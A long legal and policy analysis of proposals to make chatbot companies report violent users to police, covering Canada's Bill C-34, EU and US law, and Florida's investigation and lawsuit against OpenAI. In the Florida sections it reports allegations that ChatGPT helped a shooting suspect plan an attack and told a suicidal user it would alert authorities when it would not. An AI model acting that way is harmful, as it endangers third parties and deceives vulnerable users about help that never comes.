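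Some people think British Columbia should pass its own reporting law rather than wait for the federal government. The legal commentator kylaleelawyer argues in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the legislature could do this in a single session, whereas the province's lawsuit will take years and rests on an untested duty. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, has also called for a provincial law. British Columbia already has its own law on intimate images posted without consent, which provides some precedent.

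A provincial law would have drawbacks. The province would have to enforce it against a company in California over decisions employees made there. Other provinces might choose different thresholds, creating the patchwork Glumac was trying to avoid. But if the government believes one phone call might have saved eight lives, it needs to explain more fully why it decided to leave the matter to a slower federal process.

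### Two existing duties that advocates cite

Van Dort's main model is 18 U.S.C. 2258A, the federal statute on child sexual exploitation online. A provider that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit, runs the tipline and forwards reports to the right police force in the United States or abroad. Marple said that during his time at OpenAI, the investigations team contacted law enforcement mainly about this kind of material. A new duty would therefore add to the compulsory reporting that the company's staff already do.

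The analogy is weaker when it comes to what reviewers must recognise. An image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, and possessing it is illegal whatever the owner plans to do. A violent message may be a plan, fiction or venting. Even in child protection, Congress required providers to report only apparent offences. Section 2258A permits them to report signs that an offence involving such material is being planned, but does not compel them to. A duty to report possible future shootings would therefore go beyond what the original law demands.

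The European Union has gone further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a broad law on online services, covers any hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely. It applies to small services too, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. The company must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. If it cannot identify that country, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. The article requires only a suspicion and does not say that the danger must be imminent, so it is much closer than the American statute to what British Columbia wants.

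It is unclear whether Article 18 covers ChatGPT. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. ChatGPT stores past conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. But its main business is writing answers, and a company could argue that the storage is incidental. No regulator is widely known to have applied Article 18 to a chatbot. Van Dort expects companies to adapt easily to an American duty because many already operate under the European one. This expectation is unsupported for chatbot makers, since nobody has shown that they treat Article 18 as binding on them.

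| | 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Article 18, Digital Services Act | Canada's Bill C-34, section 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Before a House of Commons committee |
| Who reports | Online providers | Hosting services; unclear for chatbots | Large social media and chatbot operators, among others |
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of child sexual exploitation | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person |
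| Recipient | CyberTipline, which informs police | National police or judicial authorities | RCMP |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No; guidelines would say when a company "should" report |
| Penalty for silence | Fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers and $600,000 for others, rising for repeat violations | Set by each country, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | None attached to the guidelines themselves |

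### Canada's digital safety bill

In the weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers spoke in general terms. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said all options were on the table, the Lethbridge Herald reported. Marc Miller, whose department was preparing a law on online harms, told The Canadian Press that legislation was necessary but that its content was "still to be determined". Emily Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor, thought ministers should consider a reporting rule but warned them not to treat it as something easy that everyone had overlooked, because such a rule is very hard to draft without side effects.

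Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media services and chatbots. The chatbot rules would apply to services above a user threshold that the government has yet to set, and to smaller services that it designates as risky. Section 17 would require the commission to publish guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP about a person who may kill or seriously injure someone. The guidelines would also cover what information to send and how, which could prevent warnings from taking a roundabout route, as OpenAI's did in the Brazilian case.

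The threshold in section 17 is much lower than OpenAI's. It requires "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk and does not mention imminence. The bill uses the stricter phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" elsewhere, so the drafters presumably chose "suspect" on purpose. This test would very probably have covered a conversation that alarmed some of OpenAI's own reviewers, but also a great many conversations by people who never hurt anyone, though the commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it wrote the details.

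However, the bill does not require anyone to follow the guidelines. It defines a chatbot operator's duty to act responsibly as compliance with sections 49 to 57 and certain commission orders, but not with section 17. According to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), Sharma welcomed the bill the day after Miller introduced it but said it lacked the police-reporting requirement her province had asked for.

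Regulations might fill the gap without any amendment to the bill. Section 52 would oblige chatbot operators to take whatever measures the regulations prescribe when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. That wording seems broad enough to include a requirement to call the police, and section 52 is on the list of binding duties. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. Compelled reporting may be one of them, in which case Parliament would pass the bill without voting on whether chatbot companies must report their users.

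If a user tells a chatbot that they intend to hurt themselves or someone else, Section 51 instead requires the service to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes this as a duty to refer conversations, possibly to the RCMP. That reading is strained, because Section 51 does not require the service to send the user's messages anywhere.

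The same article gives a better account of section 58, under which chatbot companies would have to disclose their criteria and processes for alerting the RCMP, "if any exist". A company with no process could therefore apparently comply by saying so. Still, the disclosures would give the commission information that Canadian officials had to summon OpenAI's executives to obtain. The equivalent section for social media companies also requires them to disclose the number of notifications and the names of the police forces that received them.

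Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum penalty under other parts of the bill at $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and notes that the bill creates no general right for individuals to sue over online harms. None of the bill's section headings mentions immunity for companies that report in good faith. Immunity would matter because Canadian privacy law lets companies disclose personal information in emergencies, but a case could give "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk without being an emergency. A company that followed the guidelines and reported such a case might then have to defend itself against a privacy complaint.

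The bill would also require social media companies that remove violent or terrorist content to preserve it for a year, so that police could still obtain it, but its chatbot rules contain no matching duty. If an operator banned a user, decided against a referral and deleted the messages, investigators might have nothing to consult after an attack.

In December 2026 C-34 was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Miller said on 1 December that the government was open to amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026). Four days later, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. It added that ministers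 always claim to be open to changes and rarely mean it. The government has a majority, so a compulsory reporting clause would need Miller's support. The committee has mainly argued over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill, but he was talking about the real-world effects of online hate.

### The position in the United States

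Van Dort found no US law that requires a provider to report credible threats of violence. In 2020 and again in 2021, Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which would have required online services to report suspected terrorism, violent crime and serious drug offences to the Justice Department. Services that failed to report could have lost the protection of Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what their users post. The bill did not pass. It was designed for social networks, and the threat of losing Section 230 protection might not work against a chatbot company, because the chatbot, not the user, writes half of the conversation.

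Several newer laws regulate chatbots directly, but they don't require companies to tell police about threats to other people. Reports that cite them as precedents for compelled reporting are therefore mistaken. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. It also adds protections for minors. New York has a similar law on suicidal users. These laws show that legislators are willing to require chatbots to recognise dangerous statements, at least when the speaker is the person in danger.

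### Does a duty to report require a duty to search?

Companies can report only the threats they notice, but the laws discussed here separate a duty to report from a duty to search. Section 2258A does not require providers to screen content or monitor accounts. The Digital Services Act forbids EU countries from imposing a general obligation to monitor. Under section 12 of C-34, nothing in the Act requires an operator to "proactively search" its service for harmful content. Legislators separate the two duties to avoid ordering companies to scan everybody's messages.

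The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by monitoring users less, as Lior warned. Many companies search for child abuse material without any legal obligation, which is somewhat reassuring. But they can do much of that work by comparing files with a database of known images, which is cheap and accurate. There is no such database for plans that exist only in one person's conversations. Finding them takes software that interprets language and people who review what it flags, and a company can easily cut those expenses. OpenAI is unlikely to stop monitoring altogether while it faces so many lawsuits, but a smaller company that gets little public attention might never start.

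Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as knowing about a threat. If a software flag is enough, companies will have to report conversations that no person has read, or hire enough people to read them all. If a human reviewer has to know, a company can avoid the duty by ignoring the flags. The lawsuit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas alleges that the company flagged his account 38 times. A duty based on human knowledge might never have applied to those flags, even if they had concerned a threat to other people. To close this gap, a law could also cover threats that a company should have known about. But a company could then defend itself only by showing that it had searched properly, so the law would in effect require companies to search.

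C-34 may already require companies to detect threats automatically. Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, which it cannot do unless the system checks every conversation for such statements as it happens. Section 12 says that the company need not search, but the two sections can perhaps be reconciled, since the chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it, and no employee need see the result. Once the system has recognised a threat, however, the company holds information that section 17 suggests it should consider passing to the RCMP. Parliament would therefore have created most of a reporting system, even though the bill says that companies need not search.

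Even that system would respond only if a user expressed an intention, and Ikner expressed none in the messages that the Florida Phoenix quoted. To cover a case like his, a law would have to require companies to search months of conversation for patterns. This also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that compelling companies could turn their investigators into government agents and their work into unreasonable searches.

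British Columbia has asked for something narrower. Glumac wanted reporting thresholds for cases in which "serious safety concerns or credible risks are identified", which covers only risks that somebody has already identified. If the duty goes no further, a regulator will need another way to notice when a company has stopped looking for them. The most modest solution would be to make companies disclose how many conversations their software flags, how many of those a person reads, and how many staff read them. A sharp fall in any of these numbers after a reporting law took effect would be a warning sign, and the regulator could see it without reading users' messages.

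## The case against compelled reporting

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government came under pressure to make chatbot companies report threats to police, but it left that requirement out of Bill C-34. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, approved of the omission, though he disliked much of the rest of the bill. He wants the law to require companies to explain how they decide whom to report, but not to require them to report more people.

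In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist proposes requiring companies to publish their full safety policies, including the standards staff use when a case might call for more than a flag or a ban, and yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the published standards looked too strict, he would have the government help develop uniform ones. He therefore accepts that the state may eventually help set a threshold for reporting, but he objects to a low one and wants disclosure to come first.

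### Chats as private correspondence

A reporting law depends on what users write, whereas a law requiring a chatbot to give more accurate answers or refuse some topics can work without anyone studying the user. Geist argues that if the threshold for reporting is too low, people could face a police investigation "or worse" over something they typed in private.

In 2021 the Canadian government proposed making online platforms monitor users' posts and report some of them to police within tight deadlines. Critics said this would turn companies into agents of law enforcement, and the government started again. Its next attempt, Bill C-63, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most kinds of harmful content. The Department of Justice cited both safeguards when it argued that the bill complied with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Geist (2026) recounts this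 history in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* and argues that a chatbot prompt, which only the user and the provider normally see, is much closer to a private message than to a public post.

C-34 keeps the exemption for private messages, but in the text on the Parliament of Canada website the exemption applies only to social media and certain other online services. The act's duties would therefore cover a violent fantasy typed to ChatGPT but not the same words sent privately to a friend on a social network. The drafters could hardly have exempted private messages to chatbots and still regulated chatbots, because a chatbot offers only one-to-one conversation.

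Geist also expects reporting rules to spread beyond chatbots. Technology companies carry almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, and he sees no good reason to treat a chatbot differently. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google actively monitor their emails and report on them. His worry has some basis in C-34. OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) warns that the bill could cover cloud storage, gaming and message boards, and the guidelines on notifying the RCMP would apply to any service the bill regulates. Email and text messages seem less likely to be covered because the bill exempts private messaging.

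Legislators could also reasonably impose a reporting duty on chatbot companies that they would not impose on Gmail, because an email provider delivers a message for somebody else to read, whereas a chatbot answers it and may help with whatever the user is planning. Geist's comparison shows that users have as much to lose in both cases, but not that the companies play the same role.

### Watching everyone to find a few

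Nigel Hannaford (2026) wrote a report on Bill C-34 for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill. He argues that a company cannot reliably find every dangerous conversation without examining all of them, so people reading about terrorism, crime or mental illness come under the same scrutiny as the few who intend harm. He expects companies that face large penalties and vague duties to keep more data, monitor more closely and disclose more to the police.

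The first half of this follows almost from logic alone. The second is a prediction, but a plausible one, because OpenAI recently loosened its referral criteria under political pressure even though no statute required it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has taken a narrower position. In December 2025 it compared chat logs to letters and emails, and said police should need a warrant to obtain them. It asked companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and regularly publish the number of demands they receive. These positions concern government demands for data, not voluntary disclosure by companies. The warrant principle applies fairly well to compelled reporting, because the state would receive private messages without a judge's approval. The request for advance notice does not apply, because nobody would want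 a company to warn a suspected attacker that it was about to call the police.

Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Star in *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that she expects more litigation over what responsibility companies have to report. She was not taking a position on whether they should have one. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) accepts that "some deeply disturbing content may require intervention" but wants C-34 to define harmful content and chatbot behaviour more precisely. Neither organisation has declared opposition to every reporting duty.

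The main reply to the surveillance argument, made by supporters of a duty to report, is that the companies already scan conversations. The technology blog Techdirt blames this scanning on demands for liability, arguing that a family's lawsuit over a suicide led OpenAI to announce that it would "spy on user conversations" and report some to police. That account has the order partly wrong. OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025, but its staff had debated whether to refer Van Rootselaar two months earlier. The lawsuit may have prompted the company to tell the public about scanning that had already begun.

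If companies will scan chats anyway, the choice is between secret rules and public ones. This argument is strong against people who think their chats would be private without a law, but weaker against Geist, who also wants public rules. It also overlooks the privacy options that a mandate could remove. A company that scans voluntarily can stop, or offer customers who care about privacy a chatbot whose conversations its staff cannot read. A law requiring companies to search chats would rule out that product, though a law limited to threats a company already knows about would not.

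### Judging a stranger by a chat

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay by Robert Diab for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, focuses on how little a chatbot company knows. Diab, who teaches law at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, thinks chatbot companies are in a worse position than banks and doctors, who already have reporting duties, because the companies would have to interpret language and predict behaviour from it.

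Professionals struggle to assess threats even though they consider a person's intent, capability, inclination, psychiatric or criminal history, and access to weapons. A chatbot company usually has only the messages. Diab adds that police knew Van Rootselaar well before the attack. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and police had seized guns from the household, which their lawful owner then petitioned to get back. Police and hospital staff had not prevented the shooting, even though they knew far more about her than OpenAI did.

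These facts also support compelled reporting. The police knew about the hospital stays and the guns, while OpenAI presumably knew only about the chats. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police the chats as well. A company's ignorance of a user's life is a good reason not to let it decide whether that user is dangerous, but a much weaker reason to keep the messages from people who could check them against other records.

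Diab would answer that officers already struggling with digital evidence would have to do this for every ambiguous case a company reported to protect itself. Real attackers are so rare among chatbot users that even an accurate system would mostly pick out harmless people. Neither Geist nor Diab gives an example of a chatbot user harmed by a mistaken report, so on this point their essays rest on reasoning about incentives.

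Diab accepts that an independent agency of threat assessors, like the expert panel in Van Dort's proposal, could reduce over-reporting and make it clearer who is accountable. He rejects it because the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would still see only fragments. Giving the agency access to health and police records would fix the second problem, but would also let it combine people's private chats with their medical histories. Many opponents of reporting would find that worse than the current system.

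Supporters of a duty can also offer protections to people whom companies report by mistake. A user who does not know about a referral cannot contest it, so a statute could require the company to tell the person once any danger had passed and to correct what it had told the police. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends routes for complaints, appeals and human review in chatbot regulation generally. A voluntary system could include the same protections, but the company would be free to withdraw them.

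### People in distress who stop talking

Diab shares the companies' worry that people in distress will stop confiding in chatbots if anything they say could lead to a police report. Hannaford and EFF make similar predictions about sensitive subjects in general.

There is good evidence that many people have such conversations. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots. The report also says that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people a week or more.

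There is much less evidence that reporting would silence users. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, published on the technology site Futurism, reported that some users were furious when OpenAI disclosed its referral practice in August 2025. Their anger suggests that they had thought their chats were private. It doesn't show that they changed what they wrote, and ChatGPT remained very widely used.

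Research on government surveillance gives the prediction some support. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Visits fell immediately, and the longer trend turned downwards. People seem to avoid topics that might look suspicious when they believe the state is watching, even when reading about them is legal.

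The Wikipedia readers Penney studied were satisfying their curiosity, however, and many could do without the article. Someone in despair at two in the morning may have a stronger need to talk and fewer alternatives, but may also have more to fear from a visit by police. The Wikipedia figures don't show which of these matters more. OpenAI could probably find out, because it can estimate how many conversations show signs of suicidal intent and could compare the rate before and after its August 2025 announcement or the publicity about Tumbler Ridge. It would have to allow for changes in who uses ChatGPT, but even a rough comparison would improve on the evidence either side has now.

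If compelled reporting made users less willing to confide in chatbots, the harm would also depend on how well chatbots help. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, they can respond well when someone states an intention to die but are inconsistent when the signs are vaguer. In one test, a user wrote that they wondered about death but didn't know how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

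A health ethics researcher at Simon Fraser University, writing in The Tyee (2026), starts from the same facts as Diab but points towards a different conclusion. The researcher describes the chatbot as a "digital confessional" and says OpenAI made a clinical-style judgment it was not equipped to make, but then cites the same clinical duty as Lior. Conversations in clinics can remain confidential even with an exception for serious threats. Clinics have an advantage, though, because a therapist can explain the exception at the first appointment and ask a patient what an alarming remark meant before calling anyone.

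### Dangerous users who go elsewhere

A person planning an attack can avoid ChatGPT by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a sufficiently powerful computer. No company receives conversations with a model run this way, so none can report them. If would-be attackers moved to such models, a reporting law would mostly lead companies to report people who had nothing to hide.

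The known cases show little sign of such a move. The Las Vegas bomber, Ikner and Van Rootselaar all used ChatGPT under ordinary accounts. Van Rootselaar returned to it after OpenAI banned her, when she had an obvious reason to try something else. People in crisis may not plan carefully enough to hide, and they seem to value convenience as everyone does. But all three acted before the arguments over Tumbler Ridge made police referrals widely known, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a cautious attacker would do in 2027.

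A law could also drive companies out of Canada. Hannaford predicts that some will leave rather than accept unclear duties and severe penalties. That seems unlikely for a large company, since C-34's chatbot duties resemble those in California and New York, but a smaller one might decide that Canadian users are not worth the legal risk. Those users would then have fewer and perhaps less safe services to choose from.

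Even if dangerous users do move, the objection applies equally to voluntary referrals, since an attacker who fears the police has no reason to care whether a statute or a company policy brought them. It also creates a problem for Geist, because the more precisely a company describes what it reports, the easier its criteria are to evade. C-34 would partly address this, because companies would give the regulator details of the circumstances in which they notified police but would have to leave those details out of the version they publish.

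### Voluntary standards and hasty laws

Two people BetaKit interviewed in February 2026 objected to the government's approach. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Mike Zajko, the University of British Columbia sociologist, warned that policies written in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and may create new risks. The FSU case partly supports Zajko's warning, since a duty modelled on Tumbler Ridge would probably not have covered it.

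Diab would have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with input from police and mental-health professionals. He would model these on the assurances that Solomon obtained from Altman in March 2026, and seek similar agreements with the other large AI companies. This would be quicker than legislation, and officials could revise the standards as they learned what worked. Diab also suspects that the real failure before Tumbler Ridge was in mental-health care and crisis services, which no reporting rule would fix.

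The March agreement is not an encouraging precedent. OpenAI would not confirm the commitment Solomon had announced on old cases. With a voluntary agreement, the public may not learn what the company promised, and the government has no penalty to impose if the company breaks that promise. MediaPolicy.ca reported that one witness who supports C-34 told the House of Commons heritage committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed".

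The privacy objections also apply to voluntary standards. A company that agrees with a minister to refer more users to the police exposes them just as a statute would, but without a debate in Parliament. Geist's argument is stronger than Diab's on this point. Disclosure would at least let people see what a company and a minister had agreed.

### What disclosure would have changed in June 2025

If Geist's rule had been in force when OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's messages, the company would already have published its test of credible and imminent planning. But the rule would not have required staff to apply a different test, so if they concluded that the messages did not meet it, nobody would have called the RCMP. The yearly total would not have revealed that decision, because it counts only the people a company reports, not those it considers reporting but does not. The total for 2025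 also might not have been published before the attack on 10 February 2026.

Disclosure could have helped indirectly if people had read the test early in 2025, decided that "imminent" was too strict and pressed OpenAI to loosen it, but publicity on its own might instead have pushed the company towards reporting fewer people. When OpenAI published a test requiring an imminent threat in August 2025, six months before the attack, the reaction Al-Sibai described was anger that the company reported anyone at all. Canadian ministers demanded changes to the threshold only after eight people had died.

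The same uncertainty affects some of the mandates. The table compares Geist's rule with three others, assuming that OpenAI's staff would have interpreted the messages as they actually did.

| Rule in force in June 2025 | Would OpenAI have had to report Van Rootselaar? |
|---|---|
| Geist's disclosure rule | No |
| C-34's guidelines on notifying the RCMP | No, though the guidelines might have said that it should |
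| Van Dort's mandate for credible threats of serious imminent harm | Probably not, unless a regulator or expert panel judged imminence differently |
| A mandate covering any reasonable suspicion of a risk of death or serious injury | Very probably |

Only the last would very probably have given the police her name, and Geist most opposes that kind of low threshold. The alternative to compelled reporting would most likely not have changed the June decision, but a law strict enough to change it would also cover many people who never hurt anyone.

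Disclosure would have made more difference after the attack, when ministers had to summon OpenAI's executives to learn how its policies worked. But Geist also says people should judge the company by whether it followed its own process. A published policy and a yearly total can't show that without an independent audit of individual cases.

American laws on suicide offer a starting point. Most of those that require chatbots to have a suicide protocol also require aggregate figures on referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report each year how often they directed users to crisis services, as JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* explains. These figures count offers of help, which carry much less risk for the user than a call to the police. Data & Society also asks for rates of false positives and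 false negatives, and for audits after a product's release. For threats of violence, a false positive is a person reported as dangerous who was not planning violence, and a false negative is someone like Van Rootselaar, who was planning it but was not reported. Companies usually learn of false negatives only from the news.

C-34 adopts much of Geist's plan. Chatbot companies would have to disclose how many times they notified police, which forces they told, and any criteria they use. An employee who complains to the new Digital Safety Commission about how the company is meeting its duties could ask the commission to keep their identity secret, which might have mattered to the employees who wanted to call the RCMP. But the bill gives "a person in Canada" the right to complain, which may exclude reviewers in California, and declining to report a user would not by itself breach any of the company's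 duties.

The bill defers the decision on whether to make reporting compulsory. Within three years of the relevant section coming into force, the minister must begin a review that considers how well companies' own reporting works. The minister must consult the RCMP, recommend whether to compel reporting, and present the report to Parliament within a year after the review ends. Later reviews take place every five years, an interval Geist mistakenly applies to the first. The reviewers could learn little from totals alone, such as OpenAI's count of 200 referrals.

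## The view that the chatbot's answers are the fault, and Florida's criminal investigation

Most of the dispute is about what a company should do after a user writes something alarming, but James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, objects mainly to the chatbot's replies. He argues that ChatGPT helped the man accused of the FSU shooting to plan it, and he has said much less about whether OpenAI should have called the police. If the chatbot's answers are at fault, the obvious remedy is a chatbot that refuses to help. It could refuse immediately, without any employee having to read the user's messages.

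### From inquiry to criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026 in a post on X. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". At first, the inquiry concerned public safety, national security and child protection, according to WPTV, a Florida television station.

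Twelve days later, after prosecutors had read Ikner's messages, the state opened a criminal investigation. Uthmeier told a press conference in Tampa that Ikner had asked ChatGPT about his weapons and about when more people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office's official announcement, quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

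According to the announcement, prosecutors demanded all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026. They asked for the same material on cooperation with the police, including policies on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime". If OpenAI had changed any of these policies, it had to supply each version and the date of the change. Prosecutors also requested organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and everything the company had said publicly about the attack.

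Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes these as policies on training the language model. But "internal training materials" about threats more naturally means instructions for staff. Nothing on the list concerns how OpenAI built or tested ChatGPT, which is surprising in an investigation of a chatbot's answers. The most likely explanation is that prosecutors need to show what people at OpenAI knew. If OpenAI had policies telling staff to expect users like Ikner, or requiring them to review accounts like his, those policies would help show that the company understood the danger.

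The demand is also relevant to Tumbler Ridge, because it covers June 2025, when OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, and the months when the company made its referral criteria more flexible. The dated policies should show exactly what test the reviewers applied and when it changed, though Florida may well keep them confidential while the investigation is open.

### Can a company aid a murder without meaning to?

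Under Florida law, a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier's office relied on this rule when it opened the investigation. But Florida's standard jury instruction also requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. If a shop assistant explains how a gun works to a customer who later kills someone, the assistant is a principal only if he or she meant to help with the killing.

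Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out this step. Prosecutors could charge someone who gave Ikner the same answers with murder only if they could show that that person intended the attack to happen. The comparison still has some force, because a friend who had exchanged a thousand messages a month with Ikner might have guessed what he was planning, though suspecting the attack would not amount to intending it.

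ChatGPT is not a legal person, so Florida would have to prosecute OpenAI. States do prosecute companies, but a company is normally guilty through an employee who committed the crime in the course of their work. On the available evidence, no employee had read Ikner's messages before the attack, so it is hard to see who could have intended to help him. Prosecutors might argue that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own acts, but they would still need to show an intent behind them. A program that generates plausible replies has no obvious purpose that a jury could call an intent to kill. OpenAI's executives may have known that ChatGPT would sometimes help dangerous people, but that is different from wanting somebody to attack FSU.

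The US Supreme Court considered a related question in a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. It held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running services that the group's supporters used, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. Florida could argue that ChatGPT composed its own answers to Ikner, whereas Twitter carried other people's words. That difference makes the help more direct, but it does not show that OpenAI intended to help him commit a crime.

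A lesser charge might fit the facts better. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, or reckless disregard for human life, and does not require an intent to kill. Prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI was reckless about this kind of danger and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths. Uthmeier's office mentioned only the aiding theory in its announcement. WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats* called the investigation a "legally untested escalation", which seems fair.

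On 8 September 2026, while the OpenAI investigation was still under way (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), Uthmeier proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he sees a gap in existing law, although a prosecutor can want a clearer law without thinking the existing one useless. The new law could not apply to the FSU case, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people under criminal laws passed after the event.

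By early December 2026, Uthmeier had not announced any charges against OpenAI. The company has said it is cooperating with Florida's investigation, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026).

### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues* reported that the criminal investigation continued alongside the suit. A civil case is easier to win because the state does not have to prove intent to kill or meet the criminal standard of proof.

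*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims. Four rely on the state's consumer-protection law and concern matters such as misleading advertising and the collection of data from children under 13. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and court orders to stop the practices it describes.

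The FSU shooting is the centre of Uthmeier's public case but takes up only about seven of the complaint's 309 paragraphs. Most of the complaint's quotations from Ikner's chats come from the lawsuit filed by Tiru Chabba's widow, even though state prosecutors had read the logs, so it adds little independent evidence of what ChatGPT told him. The complaint also cites the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida graduate students, which the state alleges the suspect used ChatGPT to plot.

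The state devotes one sentence to Tumbler Ridge, saying that Van Rootselaar attacked after "extensive conversations with ChatGPT". It does not identify any answer that helped her. The chat logs due for release may not show one either, because they will leave out the conversations about weapons and explosives, which would be the best evidence of whether ChatGPT gave her practical help. For now, the public evidence that OpenAI did not alert police is much stronger than the evidence that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

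In its failure-to-warn claim, Florida argues that OpenAI should have told its own users that ChatGPT might suggest violence or self-harm. This differs from the duty to warn on which the shooting victims rely, because Florida does not argue in this claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police or the university.

None of Florida's ten claims is based on OpenAI's failure to refer a violent user to the police, and none of the orders the state requests would specifically require such a referral. The closest it comes is its account of Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. The state alleges that ChatGPT told Enneking it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, and then did not. Uthmeier repeated the complaint about this failure when he publicised the suit. But OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If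 that was already its practice, the chatbot had promised something the company did not do, and telling Enneking the truth would have been as important as calling the police.

OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, as *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reported in July. By 10 September a federal judge had sent it back to state court. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction over claims under state consumer law, even where they depended on a breach of federal law. Florida had anticipated this issue and disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint.

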